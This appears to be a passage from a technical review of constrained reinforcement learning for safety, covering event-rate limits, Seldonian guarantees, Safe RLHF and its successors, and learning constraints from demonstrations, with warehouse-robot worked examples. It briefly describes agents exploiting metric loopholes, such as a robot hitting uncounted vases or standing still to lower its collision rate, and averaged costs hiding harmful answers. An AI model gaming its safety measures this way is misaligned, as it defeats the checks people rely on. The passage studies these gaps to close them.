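The benchmark also leaves out a harm. In the easier version of the goal task, the scene includes a vase, but hitting it does not count as harm, so a robot could hit it in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. Where vases do count, touching one counts as much as touching a moving obstacle. The limit of 25 lets a robot spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact, which may be fine for vases but not for people.

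### Setting event rates instead of weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find the right penalties. They worked on characters for video games. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. For each rule they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward:

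| Rules | Training runs | Runs that followed the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The last row doesn't prove that no good weights exist for all three rules, since a finer or better-designed search might have found some. It does show how laborious guessing the weights becomes.

In their alternative, the designer states how often an event may happen. The cost is 1 at every step where the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is

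E(C) = (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ) × the probability of the event at a typical step.

Dividing by the sum in brackets turns the cost limit into a rate between 0 and 1. A designer can then set a limit such as "lava in at most 1% of steps" without any trial runs, and a multiplier for each rule determines the weights. With other kinds of cost, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn which limits would be realistic.

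Rates per step can still mislead. If a warehouse shift has 1,000 steps and each collision takes up one step, "no collision in 99% of steps" allows ten collisions per shift. The manager's limit of one collision per hundred shifts is a rate of 0.001%. A robot could also halve its collision rate by standing still until the run is twice as long.

The agent learned to follow each of five rules separately. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five at once, it followed them but failed at the task entirely. They solved this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. This is a good use of a threshold on task performance, because the other limits deal with unwanted behaviour. The method later worked with four rules on a much larger map, though training took up to 50 million steps.

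### The reply from penalties

A designer who guessed the final value of a Lagrange multiplier could use it as a fixed penalty and often get the same policy. In several of the experiments described earlier, penalties worked at least as well as constrained algorithms, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty for language models.

This reply is right about the final policy, but a limit has the advantage that people can understand it and it stays valid when the task changes. Suppose each delivery counts double before a holiday. The careful robot now earns 16 and the fast one 24. A penalty of 200 per collision used to make the two equally good, but the fast robot now scores 24 − 4 = 20, which is more than the careful robot's 16. The manager would need a penalty of 400 to make them equal again, whereas the limit of one collision per hundred shifts needs no change.

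### Guarantees for harms that the user defines

Adjusting a penalty during training doesn't guarantee that the finished policy meets the limit. Philip Thomas extended his work on high-confidence tests, described earlier, to other kinds of harm in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (*Science*, 2019), written with Bruno Castro da Silva and colleagues. They call algorithms that use such tests *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

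The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy behaves undesirably, and a permitted error rate δ. If π(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns from data D, it must satisfy

P(g(π(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user can add several such requirements, and the algorithm may report that it has found no solution. Setting g = α − E(R) gives the 2015 definition of a safe algorithm, so a reward threshold is a special case of these requirements.

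Thomas and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment concerned insulin doses for simulated diabetes. High blood sugar mostly does its damage over years, while very low blood sugar can be dangerous within hours. A dosing policy could therefore improve an overall score by preventing many highs while causing more lows. The experiment defined an increase in low blood sugar as undesirable behaviour. Ordinary learning could return policies that caused such an increase, whereas the Seldonian algorithm was designed to reject a policy unless the data gave enough evidence that it was safe.

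In the warehouse, g could be the collision rate minus 1%. After n shifts without a collision, the manager can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound falls to 1% after 299 shifts. The fast robot, which collides in 2% of shifts, would have only about a 0.2% chance of completing 299 shifts without a collision. But the confidence applies only to g, not to harms that g doesn't measure.

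### Two kinds of label for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the same separation to language models. In ordinary RLHF, people give one overall judgement of each pair of answers. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so the person comparing them has to decide whether helpfulness or harm matters more.

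Dai and colleagues had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

A reward model r learns from the first ranking and a cost model c from the other labels:

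P(A is more helpful than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(c(A) − c(B))

P(A is unsafe) = σ(c(A))

Here σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The third equation makes a cost of 0 the border between safe and unsafe. The language model then learns to maximise the average reward within a limit on cost, and a Lagrange multiplier balances reward against cost.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues judged this too hard to enforce and limited the average cost instead. But safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers score −2 and 10% score +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. Costs in Safety Gym can't cancel out this way because they are never negative.

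The researchers put Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, they searched for prompts that provoked harmful answers and added them to the training data. On their test prompts, the share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess. By the usual formula, those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original.

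Each round also added new data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone. Two smaller comparisons isolate its effect better. Training on a single overall ranking made the model more helpful but improved safety much less. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjusted multiplier. However, GPT-4 judged this comparison, and the researchers tested no weights between 1 and 2, so a well-chosen fixed weight might still have matched the adjusted multiplier.

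The cost model also makes mistakes. The version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced this style of labelling, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label, so a low reward was almost no evidence of harm in those answers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that work with images as well as text.

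### Stricter limits, and limits without retraining

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses the Seldonian framework to require high confidence that the limit is met. Suppose a sample of answers has an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 4, and the limit is 0. With 400 answers, the 95% upper bound on the average cost is −0.3 + 1.65 × 4/20 = 0.03, so the model fails. With 1,000 answers, the bound is about −0.09, and the model passes. However, if the cost model scores a kind of harmful answer as safe, a larger sample doesn't correct the error and only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

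Another successor, RAD, addresses rare but severely harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a limit on the whole distribution of costs, based on *dominance*. In its simplest version, dominance requires that the new model be no more likely than a reference to exceed any given cost. Suppose the reference exceeds a cost of 0 in 10% of answers and a cost of 10 in 1%. A new model that exceeds those costs in 2% and 1.5% of answers might have a much lower average cost, but it would fail because its worst answers are more common. A model that passes may still give extremely harmful answers as often as the reference does.

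Chittepu and colleagues' own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the limit when it produces answers. It relies on a formula for the best policy when training also penalises moving away from the original model π₀:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β)

where y is an answer and β sets how strongly the policy stays close to π₀. Raising λ never raises the average cost under this formula. LARA can therefore find the right λ by repeatedly halving a range of candidates, using a small set of prompts. The system then generates several answers to each question and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

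This supports the reply from penalties, because the policy no longer jumps as λ changes. Suppose that π₀ picks the careful and fast warehouse policies equally often and β is 1:

| λ | Shifts with the fast policy | Shifts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 55% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 210 | 45% | 0.9% |

A fixed penalty of 200 can now pick out the coin toss, but the manager still has to start from the 1% limit to find that penalty.

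In tests on two models with about 3 billion parameters, values of λ below the calibrated one broke the limit, and values above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA did better than other methods that leave the model unchanged, but full Safe RLHF training gave the best results. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, it gave similar scores whether LARA used no penalty, the calibrated penalty or one that was too large. Chittepu and colleagues explain that GPT-4o-mini hardly separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Its scores for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models they used as the main judges. That explanation is plausible, but the learned judges came from the Safe RLHF project and were trained on labels similar to those used for LARA's own models, so they may make the same mistakes as LARA.

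### Learning the limit from safe behaviour

People often follow safety rules that nobody has written down as a cost. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer such rules from examples. Their demonstrators can have different and unknown goals, such as turning left or right at a junction, as long as they all respect the same limits. The method, CoCoRL, has three steps:

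1. Describe each demonstrated policy by its averages on a list of features, such as speed, position and how often the car leaves the road.
2. Treat a policy as safe if its averages are a weighted mixture of those of the demonstrations.
3. Find the policy in this set that earns the most under a new reward, using an ordinary constrained algorithm.

Step 2 works because a mixture of policies that each meet a limit on average cost also meets that limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is certain to be safe without further assumptions. They also prove that sometimes no single penalty explains two demonstrators with different rewards. In the holiday example, for instance, the same collision limit corresponds to a penalty of 200 in one season and 400 in the other.

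Experiments on random 10 × 10 grids compared CoCoRL with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from the demonstrations, and with copying the best demonstrated policy. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe over 100 repetitions, including with new goals or different movement rules. None of the inferred rewards led to safe policies. Copying was safe except when the movement rules changed.

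At a simulated junction, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of left and right turns, then drove straight on safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. When the search found no policy in the safe set, the car stopped before the junction and earned 0. A reward threshold would have classed that stop as dangerous. Policies based on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

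These results support Ray and colleagues' conjecture that limits carry over between tasks, though computers generated all the demonstrations. CoCoRL can learn a rule that the designer forgot, but only if the features capture what the rule restricts. For example, if every driver in a set of warehouse demonstrations keeps the fire exit clear, CoCoRL can't learn that rule unless a feature describes where pallets end up. It also assumes that every demonstration is safe.

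Comparisons are easier to collect than demonstrations, but they reveal less about how bad a harm is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows how this can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose 90% of runs are 1 below the cost limit and 10% are 20 above it, so the true average is 1.1 above the limit. A cost model that scores the first group −1 and the second +3 correctly ranks every run and labels it as safe or unsafe, but the average score is −0.6, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Such errors are likely because one accident often leads to others, which makes the worst runs far worse than the rest.

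Li and colleagues address this with a *dead zone*, training the model to score unsafe runs above some positive number δ instead of just above 0. If δ = 10 raised the score of the bad runs from 3 to 13, the average would be 0.4 and the policy would correctly fail. With δ = 5, the policy would still pass. They report safer policies and higher rewards than competing methods. They prove that the dead zone gives more weight to severe outcomes, but whether that weight is right depends on the δ the designer chooses.
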